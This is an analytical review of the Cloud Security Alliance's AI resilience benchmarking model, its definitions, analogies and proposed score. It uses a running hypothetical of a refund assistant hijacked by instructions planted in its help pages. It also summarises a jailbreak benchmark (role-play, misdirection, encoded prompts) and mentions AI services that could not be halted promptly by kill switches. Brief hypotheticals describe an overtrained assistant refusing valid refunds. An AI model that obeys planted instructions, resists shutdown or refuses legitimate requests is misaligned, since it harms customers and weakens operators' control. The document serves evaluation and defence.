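# The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Resilience Benchmarking Model

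## The paper and its three-part definition of AI resilience

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) defines AI resilience in three parts: how well an AI system keeps working under attack or misuse, how it recovers after a failure, and how the experience permanently changes it. *AI Resilience* (Spleiss, 2024) sets out this definition and sketches a score so that regulators and companies could rate AI systems on more than their performance in normal use. The subtitle calls the proposal a "revolutionary benchmarking model". A benchmark is a fixed test, or set of tests, for comparing AI systems.

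The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a not-for-profit industry body. In 2024 it described its work as standards, certifications and best practices for secure cloud computing. By August 2026 its description listed AI before the cloud (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The paper's lead author, Chantal Spleiss, is a consultant whom the CSA lists as a co-chair of its AI Governance and Compliance Working Group. She wrote the paper with volunteers from that group, and it credits nine contributors and 32 reviewers.

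The CSA released *AI Resilience* on 5 May 2024 and announced it with two companion papers at that month's RSA Conference, a security-industry meeting in San Francisco. The companion papers cover the security duties of organizations that use AI and the regulation of AI. Spleiss addresses government officials, regulators and industry leaders, while the CSA recommends the paper on its release page to senior executives, compliance managers, and cloud security and AI professionals. Many of these readers buy, govern or audit AI systems rather than build them, which probably explains why so much of the paper is introductory.

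The paper is 43 pages long. Part I explains the difference between governance and compliance, then gives a primer on AI covering its history, the kinds of machine learning, training methods and licensing. Part II goes through nine incidents, from Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 to Google's Gemini in 2024, and seven industries (automotive, aviation, critical infrastructure, defense, education, finance and healthcare). The model is in Part III, on pages 32 to 35, the last of which is about the differences between human and artificial intelligence. The definitions and the score take up less than two pages in total.

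### The three pillars

Spleiss adapts a definition from psychology and writes that AI resilience "consists of a system's resistance, resilience, and plasticity". She calls these the three pillars.

For example, a hypothetical retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and can grant refunds. The company requires at least 95 percent of refund decisions to follow its policy, and on an ordinary day 99 percent do. Then someone breaks into the help pages that the assistant consults and plants text instructing it to approve refunds that the policy forbids. The planted text is a stressor, an event or condition that threatens a system's performance.

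Resistance is the system's "ability to maintain a required minimal performance" against "intrusion, manipulation, misuse, and abuse". If the assistant ignores most of the planted text and still gets 96 percent of refunds right, it has resisted, even though it is doing worse than usual. All four nouns describe things people do to a system, so a supplier's faulty price list fits none of them, even though it might lower the assistant's accuracy just as much.

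Suppose the attack succeeds and accuracy falls to 80 percent. The resilience pillar concerns "the time, capacity, and capability needed to bounce back" to the required minimum performance. If the staff find the planted text and restore a clean copy of the pages after six hours, the recovery time is six hours. Spleiss does not distinguish capacity from capability. Capacity could mean the available resources, such as a backup and an engineer on call, and capability could mean the skill to use them, but that is a guess.

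Spleiss defines plasticity twice within a page. He first describes it as "a permanent change", which can be dysfunctional, like trauma or a broken bone, or functional, like the gains from training. Suppose the retailer trains the assistant on examples of planted instructions. The permanent change is functional if the next attempt barely affects the assistant, but dysfunctional if the training goes too far and the assistant from then on turns down customers who are owed a refund. The formal definition that follows instead calls plasticity a "gauge indicating its tolerance to 'make it or break it'", which permits quick action when a system fails, or else continuous improvement. A change is not a gauge, so the two definitions cannot both be taken literally. The formal one seems to combine a warning of how close the assistant is to breaking with an ability to improve.

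The term "AI resilience" is ambiguous because it names both the whole concept and one of its three pillars, the one that concerns recovery. Spleiss uses both meanings in neighbouring sentences. A retailer who hears that its assistant has low AI resilience cannot tell whether the assistant is weak overall or only slow to recover. In Part I, Spleiss also presents the whole proposal as a new way to evaluate "robustness", a word no longer used in Part III.

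Another gap is that the definitions contain only one level of performance. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026), a communications engineering paper, tracks a performance indicator *p*(*t*) over time against two levels, an intended level and a lower, minimum-required level. A system is operating normally above the intended level, degraded between the two levels, and interrupted when it stops operating. With 99 percent as the intended level and 95 as the minimum, the assistant at 96 percent is degraded but still acceptable. Spleiss's definition of resistance does not distinguish between 96 and 99 percent. Her definition of the resilience pillar also does not distinguish between an assistant that recovers to 95 percent and stays there and one that returns to its earlier performance.

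### Two rewordings

A month after the paper came out, Spleiss's *AI Resilience & Diversity* (2024), an article on the CSA's website, restated the pillars in different terms. *When AI Breaks Bad* (Rempe, 2025), published on the same site in May 2025, gave a third version. Olivia Rempe, the CSA's community engagement manager, presents her wording as that of the original model.

| Pillar | Spleiss, May 2024 | Spleiss, June 2024 | Rempe, May 2025 |
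|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Keeping the required minimum performance | "Robustness": withstanding threats with no loss of performance and no change of function | Avoiding failure |
| The resilience pillar | Time, capacity and capability needed to return to the minimum | Recovering with the function unaltered | Recovering from failure |
| Plasticity | Permanent change, good or bad; also a gauge of tolerance | Recovering to the old level or beyond it, with functional changes | Evolving in response to failure |

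The June version is much stricter about what happens during an attack. An assistant that drops from 99 to 96 percent passes the May test but fails the June one, because its performance has suffered. An assistant that switches off its refund tool until the danger is over also fails the June test, because its functionality has changed. This result is odd, since shutting down a risky function is often sensible.

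The June definition also changes recovery to mean a return to the "previous operational state", so returning to 95 percent is no longer enough, and it no longer includes the time recovery takes. Instead, the severity and frequency of the impacts must together stay below a critical threshold. In May, Spleiss had named magnitude and duration, so the two definitions treat one long attack and several short ones differently.

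The definition of plasticity changed the most. In June it became the ability to regain the old level of performance and potentially exceed it, so it no longer covers damage. Spleiss still writes that plasticity carries "significant risks", but the risks she describes come from attackers who use AI agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal), not from lasting harm to the system under attack.

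Rempe defines all three pillars in terms of failure and mentions neither a minimum level nor an attacker. Her version is broader in one way, since an assistant that misquotes a policy without being attacked now fails on resistance. It is also narrower, because plasticity begins only after something has failed. Under her wording, a team that learns from an attack its assistant blocked has not shown plasticity.

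Of the three versions, only the May 2024 one includes an explicit minimum that a company could set and test against. The June version is the only one that tries to distinguish recovery from lasting change.

### Retraining, teams and lasting damage

That distinction is hard to apply. Suppose the assistant also learns from its conversations, so restoring the help pages does not fix it. The staff have to retrain it, and accuracy returns to 99 percent. By the May definitions, this counts both as recovery under the resilience pillar and as a permanent change under plasticity. By the June definitions, it depends on whether the assistant's functionality has changed, and Spleiss does not explain how much change is enough. Retraining alters a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, which nearly always changes some of its answers. If any changed answer counts, reloading a saved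 copy is almost the only pure recovery. If only a change in what the assistant can do counts, most retraining is recovery and plasticity becomes rare.

Spleiss gives recovery from brain injury as an example of plasticity. She points out that when doctors speak of a full recovery, they mean that the function has returned, over different wiring. This is hard to reconcile with her definition of plasticity, in which the function itself changes.

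Systems engineers have avoided the problem by not drawing the line. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), a draft standard from the two main international standards bodies, has three objectives: avoiding adversity, withstanding it and recovering from it. In the draft, recovery may be smaller than the loss, equal to it or greater. The draft also uses the term "forward recovery" for restoring a system to a state it has never been in before but in which it can do its job. The retrained assistant fits that description well. In the draft, "evolution" means modifying a system in response to adversity, and it is a means to the three objectives rather than a fourth objective. The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026), keeps the same three objectives.

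An evaluator who wants to keep the CSA's resilience and plasticity pillars separate could record a retraining under both. The resilience entry would be the number of hours until the assistant was back above the minimum, and the plasticity entry would be the difference in its behaviour before and after the retraining. Recording both does no harm as long as nobody adds them up as if they were independent.

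If the retailer's assistant has fixed weights, only people can change it, so plasticity belongs to the team, and two companies running identical copies could differ widely in it. When a system keeps learning after release, some of the plasticity belongs to the machine. Spleiss writes that such systems need far more AI resilience than static ones. But her definitions refer only to "the system", and in Part I she notes that one can view AI as a technology, a system with one or more models, a business application or a user platform. Each view would put the system's boundary in a different place.

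Other writers on resilience draw the system's boundary widely. ISO/IEC note in the draft that a system's resilience often depends on the other systems that support, maintain and repair it. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems are socio-technical, shaped by the people and institutions around them, before they narrow their survey to the technical side. The Cloud Security Alliance's later usage also tends toward a wide boundary. For the AI resilience research center it launched in August 2026, the organization describes resilience as what lets an organization "take the hit and keep operating". A wide boundary seems right for the resilience pillar as well, since staff found the planted text in the example. The drawback is that a rating then describes a deployment, including its people and backups, so a buyer cannot apply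 it to the same model elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether plasticity is good. On the May 2024 account, a broken bone and a trained muscle both show it, so a buyer who sees a high degree of plasticity also needs to know whether the system changed for better or worse under stress. If plasticity measures tolerance, it looks more like a safety margin, and more of it would be better. If it is the ability to come back stronger, as in the June account, it is good by definition, and the change in the overcautious assistant that now refuses honest customers would need a different term. This matters because the proposed score gives plasticity its own number alongside the other two pillars.

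The first page of Part III also describes AI resilience in a way that does not fit the three pillars well. Spleiss writes that it "encompasses generalization (avoidance of overfitting) and adaptability to new tasks". A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Neither generalization nor adaptability requires a stressor. If a customer asks about gift cards for the first time, nobody has attacked the assistant and nothing has failed, so there is nothing to resist or recover from. Generalization would count as resistance if "stressor" covered anything unfamiliar, but the formal definition of resistance lists only intrusion, manipulation, misuse and abuse. The passage is better read as using the term in a looser, earlier sense.

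### The same words in other vocabularies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead treats generalization and robustness as a single characteristic. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST is now revising, defines "robustness or generalizability" as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC (2023), in a standard on neural networks, use robustness in much the same way and class it as a part of reliability. Robustness in this sense is broader than the CSA's resistance, because the circumstances need not be hostile. It is also more demanding, because the system has to maintain its level of performance, not just stay above a minimum.

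Elsewhere, "resistance" and "robustness" are close to interchangeable. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms for critical infrastructure, lists "resistance" as a synonym of robustness and gives an example that sets a minimum, with at least 80 percent of households still having power after an earthquake. Spleiss's switch from one word to the other in June 2024 has precedent, but the new word does not imply the change of standard that came with it.

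NIST, much like the CSA, uses "resilience" in both a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a resilient system can withstand unexpected events, or can keep its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. In the narrow sense, resilience is the "ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". The broad sense covers most of resistance, and the narrow sense matches the resilience pillar, except that the system must return to normal function rather than to a minimum. The assistant that switched off its refund tool would also be acceptable under the broad sense, as a case of graceful degradation. Neither sense includes plasticity.

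Eigner and colleagues combined several of NIST's definitions into a sequence. A resilient system prepares for disruption, maintains its essential capabilities under stress, even in a degraded state, and then recovers its full capabilities within a time that suits its mission. This definition includes two levels of capability, essential and full, that the CSA's definitions lack, and a preparation stage that no pillar covers.

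*Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) uses two comparisons to distinguish robustness from resilience. If two systems perform equally well before the same attack, the one that performs better afterward is more robust. If an attack leaves two systems equally degraded, the one that has recovered further after a given time is more resilient. The retailer could run both tests on two candidate assistants. Plasticity has no equally simple test, because someone must first decide which lasting changes count and whether they are welcome.

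Machine-learning researchers use "plasticity" to mean a network's ability to keep learning from new data, which can fade over long training. This ability matters for methods such as continual fine-tuning, in which developers update a model by training each version on top of the one before. This meaning doesn't involve damage, and a network that learns easily may never have faced an attack or any other stressor. Conversely, a system can be plastic in Spleiss's sense even if its network is frozen, because its owners can replace the network after an incident and so change the system permanently. Engineers who write about resilience use the term in a sense closer to Spleiss's. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) contrasts elastic designs, which must be able to recover repeatedly, with plastic ones, which must maintain their performance in the new configuration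 they adopt after a disturbance.

The CSA's definition is most likely to be confused with the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The report uses several of the same words but defines resilience as an ability of societies. It sorts the measures that build resilience into four overlapping kinds, and gives examples of each for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Resistance measures, such as multi-factor authentication, make a shock less likely or less severe before it arrives. Absorption measures, such as isolating infected systems while backups carry on, keep critical functions running during the shock. Recovery measures, such as restoring from offline copies, return functions to normal. Adaptation measures, such as incentives to report incidents, change society so that the next shock does less harm.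 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same sequence but adds "identify" at the start.

"Resistance" means different things in the CSA's model and the international report. In the CSA's model, it describes how a system performs during an attack, which is absorption in the international report. An assistant that stays at 96 percent with planted text in its help pages has shown the CSA's resistance. Bengio and colleagues would call a stronger login on those pages a resistance measure, because it might have kept the text out.

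## The analogies with psychology, materials and evolution

Spleiss takes her three pillars of AI resilience from psychology and explains them by comparison with materials and the immune system. She argues for regulation by comparing AI development to biological evolution. Part III of the paper reports no experiments, so these analogies are the main support for dividing AI resilience into three parts and for having governments require it.

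### Resisting, bouncing back and growing

Spleiss borrows a definition of resilience as the ability to resist stressors, bounce back from them and grow from them. She credits it to *Conceptualizing and measuring psychological resilience* (Den Hartigh and Hill, 2022), but in that article Den Hartigh and Hill argue against combining the three. They describe them as the most popular ways of defining resilience in psychology, but consider them different concepts. They would use the name only for bouncing back, the process of returning to the previous state after a stressor. They point to engineering physics, which separates such concepts with precise mathematics. They argue that the choice of definition matters because it guides what researchers measure and which treatments they try.

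Spleiss could accept much of this, since she rates the three pillars separately as well as together. But to treat them as parts of one quality, she would need some evidence that they occur together, and the article offers none. It doesn't show, for example, that systems which resist attacks well also tend to recover quickly.

Her division closely resembles one in *Resilience and active inference*, which draws on an extensive literature review and distinguishes inertia (resisting change), elasticity (returning to good states) and plasticity (expanding the repertoire of good states). Plasticity there covers only improvement, whereas Spleiss's May 2024 version also covers damage. Psychologists have not agreed on this scheme or any other. According to *Psychological Resilience in Surgery*, even the World Health Organization's publications on mental health lack a shared, consistently applied definition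 of resilience.

Spleiss concedes that resilience is hard to measure in people, and cites *A methodological review of resilience measurement scales* (Windle, Bennett and Noyes, 2011). The paper reviewed 15 questionnaires, along with four revised versions, and gave each up to two points on nine properties, such as whether people get similar results when they take it twice. Scores ranged from 2 to 7 out of a possible 18. Missing information earned no points, so a low score does not prove that a questionnaire is bad. Still, the review found no "gold standard" to check the others against, and only one questionnaire had usable evidence that it could detect change over time. Studies of resilience had classed from 25 to 84 percent of their subjects as resilient.

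All but one of the questionnaires asked about resources that help people cope, such as family support, and not about recovery itself. Someone evaluating an AI system could easily do the same by counting backups and on-call engineers instead of timing a recovery. But the evaluator has a big advantage over a psychologist, who can't put one person through the same crisis 20 times from the same starting point. The retailer can make 20 copies of its refund assistant, attack them all and compare the results.

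### Stiffness, elasticity and permanent deformation

Psychologists got the phrase "bouncing back" from materials science. *Resilience in Adult Health Science Revisited* gives the example of a tennis ball, which can bounce only by flattening into an oval when it hits the ground and then regaining its shape.

Engineers study such behaviour by pulling on a rod and measuring how far it stretches. Stress, *σ*, is the force divided by the area of the rod's cross-section, and strain, *ε*, is the stretch divided by the original length. For small loads the two are proportional:

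*σ* = *Eε*

Here *E* is the material's stiffness. For steel it is about 200 gigapascals, so a stress of 200 megapascals stretches a one-metre rod by one millimetre. If the rod returns to its original length when unloaded, the deformation was elastic. Above a certain stress, the yield strength, part of the stretch is permanent. This is called plastic deformation, and in mild steel it begins at roughly 250 megapascals.

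Spleiss likens resistance to stiffness. But stiffness is how little a material deforms under any load, while resistance in her definition means staying above a required minimum. Glass is far stiffer than rubber, yet it shatters far more easily. Yield strength would be a closer match, because it marks the load at which lasting damage begins.

Materials science also has a quantity called resilience, the energy per unit volume that a material can absorb and release without permanent deformation. It equals *Y*²/2*E*, where *Y* is the yield strength and *E* is the stiffness, so the stiffer of two materials with the same yield strength is less resilient. If AI systems behaved the same way, strengthening one pillar could weaken another. Spleiss does not discuss such a trade-off, and it is far from obvious that software has one, but the analogy gives no support for assuming that the pillars improve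 together.

The equation also omits time, which is central to the resilience pillar. A tennis ball recovers its shape without anyone diagnosing a problem, but the retailer's six-hour recovery depends on how quickly people notice the planted text and find a clean copy.

Spleiss gives a broken bone and a "point of failure" in a material as examples of harmful plasticity. Materials scientists would object that breaking is different from deforming plastically, and that glass breaks with almost no plastic deformation. Work hardening would have been a better example, because it is a permanent change that both helps and harms. Bending metal past its yield strength makes it harder to bend again, but also less able to deform before it breaks. Similarly, retraining a model can stop it from following planted instructions but also make it turn honest customers away. Spleiss's example of a beneficial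 change is improvement through training, for which she cites a US banking bill from 1970, presumably by mistake.

The analogy with materials is weakest when applied to load. An engineer can apply 100 megapascals and then 200, and compare two rods on the same scale. Attacks on AI systems have no such unit, and one well-worded planted instruction may succeed where a thousand clumsy ones do nothing. Unlike a weight, an attacker can also search for weak points, studying each failure and trying again.

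### Immunity

Spleiss also likens resistance to the "diversified and highly dynamic approach" of the human immune system. She considers this the opposite of stiffness and thinks both are useful. For the refund assistant, a fixed filter on incoming text would be a stiff defence, and a monitor that learns from each new attack would be closer to immunity.

But an immune system that learns has changed permanently. After an infection, the body keeps memory cells that respond faster the next time, which is plasticity by Spleiss's definitions. The body also often falls ill before recovering, which belongs to the resilience pillar. So immunity is a rather good analogy for all of AI resilience, including the ways it can go wrong. An allergy is a defence against something harmless, much as an AI system might refuse a legitimate refund.

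*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities, develops the comparison in far more detail. Sun and colleagues define resistance as the capacity to withstand known threats, and resilience as the capacity to recover, adapt and improve after unforeseen ones. Their definition of resilience therefore includes much of what Spleiss calls plasticity. They cite ecologists, not the CSA, when they introduce the two properties. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*.

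Their proposal starts with a system that developers have verified to behave within a defined safety margin. Every upgrade must then keep the system within that margin, so that safety carries over from each version to the next, as in a mathematical proof by induction. Four components drive the upgrades: a fast model that responds in real time, a slower one that reasons and verifies, a "safety wind tunnel" that simulates attacks, and an external environment that supplies realistic situations. Over time the fast model absorbs what the slow one has worked out. If the safeguards cannot handle a threat, developers halt the system, redefine the margin and build a new verified starting point. This last provision is sensible, but it also implies that the induction can fail.

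Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with biology is limited, because biological systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas a catastrophic error by an advanced AI system could be irreversible. That is a reason to expose a system to simulated attacks before real ones, much as a vaccine prepares the body for infection, though the simulation protects the system only to the extent that it resembles later attacks. The limit is a bigger problem for an argument based on evolution, because evolution works through individual failures.

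### The argument from evolution

Spleiss does not set out her argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Evolution selects for both performance and persistence.
2. Markets reward AI companies for performance and tend to neglect resilience.
3. Regulators must therefore select for resilience.
4. A variety of resilience solutions makes the whole safer than a single solution would.

Her source for the claim about evolution is *Biological species is the only possible form of existence for higher organisms* (Shcherbakov, 2010). Shcherbakov asks why so many organisms reproduce sexually when cloning is simpler and passes on all of a parent's genes. His answer, which he calls "heretical", is that sex helps species resist evolution. The usual answer is the opposite, that sex supplies variety for natural selection to work on. *E. coli* makes about 0.003 changes each time it copies its genome,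 but a human embryo starts with 60 or more new mutations. He argues that a complex lineage that cloned itself would decay. Sexual species avoid this by shuffling their genes in a common pool, which helps weed out harmful mutations and also breaks up the gene combinations of exceptional individuals.

Spleiss writes that "organisms that persist over time" have a built-in protection against evolution. In Shcherbakov's account, the species persists, while each organism is a brief, unrepeatable combination of genes. He also does not describe separate tests for performance and persistence, and writes that in nature "there is no selection other than selection for survival". His article is a contentious theoretical essay. When a reviewer asked for ways to test the hypothesis, he replied that he would rather call the paper a discussion. He relies on group selection, the idea that selection acts on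 whole populations, and acknowledges that its opponents consider it too slow to matter.

The theory fits AI poorly. It starts from the difficulty of copying a large genome accurately, but a company can copy a model's weights exactly, as often as it likes, which makes deployed models more like bacteria than animals in this respect.

Spleiss adds a line saying that the species "most adaptable to change" survives, and notes that people wrongly attribute it to Darwin. This seems to conflict with Shcherbakov, who explains survival by resistance to change. The two ideas are compatible if a system should preserve its function while changing how it performs that function, which is roughly how Shcherbakov thinks a species stays the same while its members differ. Spleiss does not draw this distinction, which would also have helped the discussion of plasticity.

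A harder problem is that the survival of a species tells us little about the safety of any one member. *The evolution of universal adaptations of life is driven by universal properties of matter* compares a species to a corporation, which continues as its members come and go. A species can flourish while most of its young die. A line of refund assistants could likewise stay on the market for years while individual deployments fail and cost customers money. Most species have not survived either, as Shcherbakov points out, and looking only at the living ones makes evolution seem more reliable than it is.

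Persistence is also a doubtful goal for an AI system. *When Resilience Becomes Undesirable* (Hill, Morison and colleagues, 2024) warns that resilience can leave a person stuck in a bad state. An assistant that had learned to refuse valid refunds, and drifted back to refusing them after every correction, would be resilient in this sense. In *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026), the CSA's chief strategy officer reports that several security chiefs told him that when they tested a kill switch, some AI services could not stop at once and needed a series of isolation steps. A company wants the service to persist, with a person or a simpler system ready to take over, and sometimes that requires shutting the AI down quickly. Spleiss includes a kill switch among the general safety requirements in Part I, but the evolutionary argument does not account for it.

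The claim about markets is partly right. Companies do pay for some failures, and Spleiss's own case studies include Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Buyers can also ask for resilience directly. Leach advises them to require prompt notice of incidents and model changes in their contracts, and a tested way to leave the supplier. The market works less well when the harm falls on people who had no say in the purchase, such as the patients affected by the racially biased healthcare algorithm in Part II. The case for regulation is strong there, but it rests on the ordinary economic argument about costs that fall on outsiders and doesn't need the analogy with biology. Nor does that argument settle whether a resilience rating would work better than legal liability or compulsory insurance.

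### Standards and diversity

When a regulator selects AI systems for a chosen trait, the process is more like breeding than natural selection, and breeding for a single trait often reduces variety. Spleiss calls for AI resilience to be mandatory and also for "individual and unique approaches". If every company had to meet the requirement in the same way, an attacker who found one weakness could use it against all of them.

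In her June 2024 article, Spleiss acknowledges that standards can create "concentration risk through uniform vulnerabilities". She proposes standardizing critical interfaces and leaving organizations free to find their own solutions behind them. She mentions the Great Baltimore Fire of 1904, which led to standards for fire hydrants. Fire crews came from other cities to help, but many could not connect their hoses because the couplings did not fit. A common coupling would have solved the problem without requiring every city to buy the same pumps. Spleiss sees similar flexibility in recent rules such as NIS2 and DORA, the European Union's laws on cybersecurity and on the digital resilience of financial firms, and describes these rules as binding but vaguely worded.

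This is a reasonable compromise. A regulator could prescribe how companies report an incident or how an operator halts an AI agent, and let each company decide how to detect planted instructions. But a common software interface carries a security risk that a standard hose coupling doesn't, because a flaw in it exposes everyone who uses it to attack. Sometimes the solution itself should also be uniform. Security engineers generally advise companies to use a well-studied encryption method instead of inventing their own, which is likely to be worse. Variety helps only if the alternatives are good, and Spleiss admits that it may not be the cheapest or fastest approach.

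### Systems that fail together

Variety also helps only if different systems fail on different occasions. Suppose the retailer uses a second assistant to check every refund that the first one approves, and each assistant falls for 4 percent of planted instructions. If their failures are independent, only 0.16 percent get past both. More generally, the chance that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

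where *p* is the failure rate of each assistant and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, with 0 meaning independent and 1 meaning identical. At a correlation of 0.5, about 2.1 percent get past both, which is 13 times as many. Buying from two suppliers is no guarantee of a low correlation, since both may have built their products on the same underlying model.

Leach describes this situation in his July 2026 article. Most enterprises "rent reasoning from a few model providers", so one outage, safety failure or model change can affect many workflows at once. A company that looks diversified may still depend on a single model, cloud or orchestration layer (the software that coordinates models and tools). He recommends that managers report this concentration to their boards. His account makes the danger plausible, but neither he nor Spleiss provides measurements of how often different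 models make the same mistakes. Without them, nobody can say how much protection the diversity she proposes would provide.

Even complete independence has a drawback that she does not mention. Suppose ten retailers each face a 4 percent chance per year that an attacker breaks their assistant. If they all use the same assistant, with the same flaw, there is a 4 percent chance that all ten fail together. With ten independent assistants, a joint failure is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 34 percent. The expected number of failures is 0.4 in both cases. Diversity spreads failures out, which helps when the surviving systems can cover for the broken one, as they might in payments or power supply. It does not prevent the kind of disaster that worries Sun and colleagues, which a single system can cause alone, and having more kinds of system may create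 more ways for such a disaster to begin.

### Intelligence Awareness

Part III ends with "Intelligence Awareness", the idea that people should understand how human and machine intelligence differ instead of ranking them. Spleiss wants people to learn to work safely with systems whose abilities are unlike their own, and offers the science-fiction novel *Project Hail Mary* as an example. The idea might help in training staff, but the three pillars and the proposed score don't depend on it.

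## The proposed score and what an organization would have to measure

Spleiss gives two reasons for a new kind of rating. The first is that AI systems are close to saturating the usual performance benchmarks, meaning most of them score near the top and the tests no longer distinguish between them. The second is that those benchmarks leave resilience largely unmeasured. Saturation alone is a weak reason, because researchers can write harder performance tests, and a resilience test can saturate too once developers train against it. The second reason is stronger, because a refund assistant that gets 99 percent of ordinary cases right may still fail badly when someone plants an instruction in its help pages, and no number of ordinary cases would reveal this.

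Her main example is HELM, a large benchmark for language models from Stanford University. She writes that HELM checks resilience by testing a model on "two very different datasets", IMDB and BoolQ. This seems to be a misreading, because HELM's robustness test does not depend on how different the datasets are. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that describes HELM, measures robustness as a model's worst result across altered versions of the same question. Some alterations, such as typos, leave the right answer unchanged, and the researchers used these in 14 of their 16 core scenarios. Others change the right answer, to test whether the model notices. These required ready-made sets of altered questions, which the researchers had only for BoolQ, a question-answering test, and IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a model must classify as favourable or not.

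Her complaint still holds after the correction. HELM leaves out deliberate attacks because finding the most damaging one takes many queries that build on each other. It also leaves out security, reliability and maintainability, because they can't be assessed without knowing about the system around the model. The same limit applies to the resilience pillar. Nobody can measure how long the retailer takes to recover by sending questions to a model, because recovery depends on backups and engineers outside it.

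### Reading 16:5-8-3

Spleiss proposes a score "from 0 to 10" and gives 16:5-8-3 as an example. The 16 is the sum of the scores for the three pillars, which are resistance (5), resilience (8) and plasticity (3). Since 16 is more than 10, the range must apply to each pillar, so the highest possible total is 30.

She does not explain how a system would earn these numbers. To rate the refund assistant, someone would first have to decide:

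- which stressors to apply (planted instructions, abusive customers, a faulty price list);
- what the required minimum performance is, and who sets it;
- how to run the test, including the number of attacks and whether the attackers may learn from failed attempts;
- what performance earns a 5 or an 8 on each pillar;
- whether the three pillars should count equally;
- who does the assessing.

These decisions could easily affect scores more than the differences between systems do. If the retailer lowers its required minimum from 95 to 90 percent, the assistant's resistance score may rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. A common minimum for all AI systems wouldn't work, because a tool that reads X-rays needs a different minimum from one that grants refunds. So a resistance score of 8 means little unless the minimum is reported with it.

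Spleiss acknowledges that work remains and calls standardized metrics for resilience "essential". Companies find it hard to bring AI into their quality management systems (the procedures by which they control and correct their work) because the criteria for judging AI are unclear. She argues that in regulated industries, a third-party rating based on the score would add safety beyond the present validation, which checks only whether a system is fit for use. That is plausible, but someone must write the missing criteria before a rating can supply them. She doesn't discuss how long a rating should remain valid, which matters because a supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight.

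### What happens when the pillars are added

A system rated 16:0-8-8 has the same total as one rated 16:5-8-3, but scores zero for resistance. With whole-number scores, 90 different profiles add up to 16. Anyone who reads the whole score will see the zero, but a purchasing rule based only on a total of at least 15 would still accept the system. An organization could prevent this by also setting a minimum score for each pillar.

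The total also depends on where the scales begin and end. In this invented example, two systems have equal plasticity, which the totals leave out. Each system's resistance score is the share of attacks in which it holds the minimum, divided by ten. Its recovery score is

10 × (1 − *t*/*T*)

where *t* is its recovery time and *T* is the time that scores 0.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in which it holds the minimum | 50% | 80% |
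| Recovery time | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Resistance score | 5 | 8 |
| Total if 24 hours scores 0 | 14.2 | 8.0 |
| Total if 168 hours scores 0 | 14.9 | 16.6 |

A day and a week are both reasonable endpoints for the recovery scale, but System A wins with the first and System B wins with the second. The ranking switches at an endpoint of about 73 hours, though neither system has changed.

Multiplying makes more sense here than adding, because recovery time matters only when resistance has failed. System A fails in half of all attacks and is down for two hours each time, so it averages one hour below the minimum per attack. System B fails in 20% of attacks and is down for 24 hours each time, so it averages 4.8 hours. That favours A if the damage builds up hour by hour, but if the attacker gets the money in the first minute, B is better because it fails less often. A has the lower average loss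 as long as the immediate loss from a successful attack is less than the loss from about 12.7 hours of downtime. The retailer can estimate that for its own business, but a regulator can't do it once for every industry, which is a good reason to publish the percentages and hours themselves.

### Profiles and diversity

Spleiss suggests that the distribution of scores across the pillars could reflect the diversity of AI systems and help a company decide which ones to combine. But two assistants built on the same model would share any flaw in that model, even if their profiles are very different because only one has a good input filter and an engineer on call. Unrelated systems can also have the same profile, such as 5-8-3.

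A profile also does not show whether two systems fail on the same attacks. Two assistants that each withstand half of all attacks both score 5 for resistance, even if each withstands the attacks that the other fails on.

Some evidence suggests that similar scores can hide such differences. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents recover from their own mistakes. On shared tasks, three models all had a median recovery time of two steps. But among the tasks on which at least one model recovered from all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8 percent, and only one did so on 52.9 percent. These figures probably overstate how different the models are, because each model attempted each task once, and two runs of the same model would also differ. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

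### Measuring resistance

The nearest existing measure is confusingly called the "Resilience Gap". MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced it with a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, defines it as

Resilience Gap = *S*₀ − *S*ₐ

where *S*₀ is the percentage of safe responses to hazardous prompts without a jailbreak and *S*ₐ is the percentage with one. A model that falls from 80 to 60 percent has a gap of 20 points.

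The benchmark tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. The attacks included role-playing, misdirection and encoded text. Of the 39 models, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 points. For five models that also accept images, the average fell by 25.27 points.

These falls may understate the real ones. An AI judge decides whether each response is safe, and MLCommons puts its error rates at 17.1 percent for "false safe" verdicts and 29.7 percent for "false unsafe" ones. Using the same judge with and without the attack keeps the comparison consistent, but the errors do not cancel out. If the two rates are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe responses, and if attacks leave them unchanged, the measured fall is only 53 percent of the real one. MLCommons considers the judge unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. The draft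 was also limited to English and to single exchanges, so it did not test attacks that build up over a long conversation.

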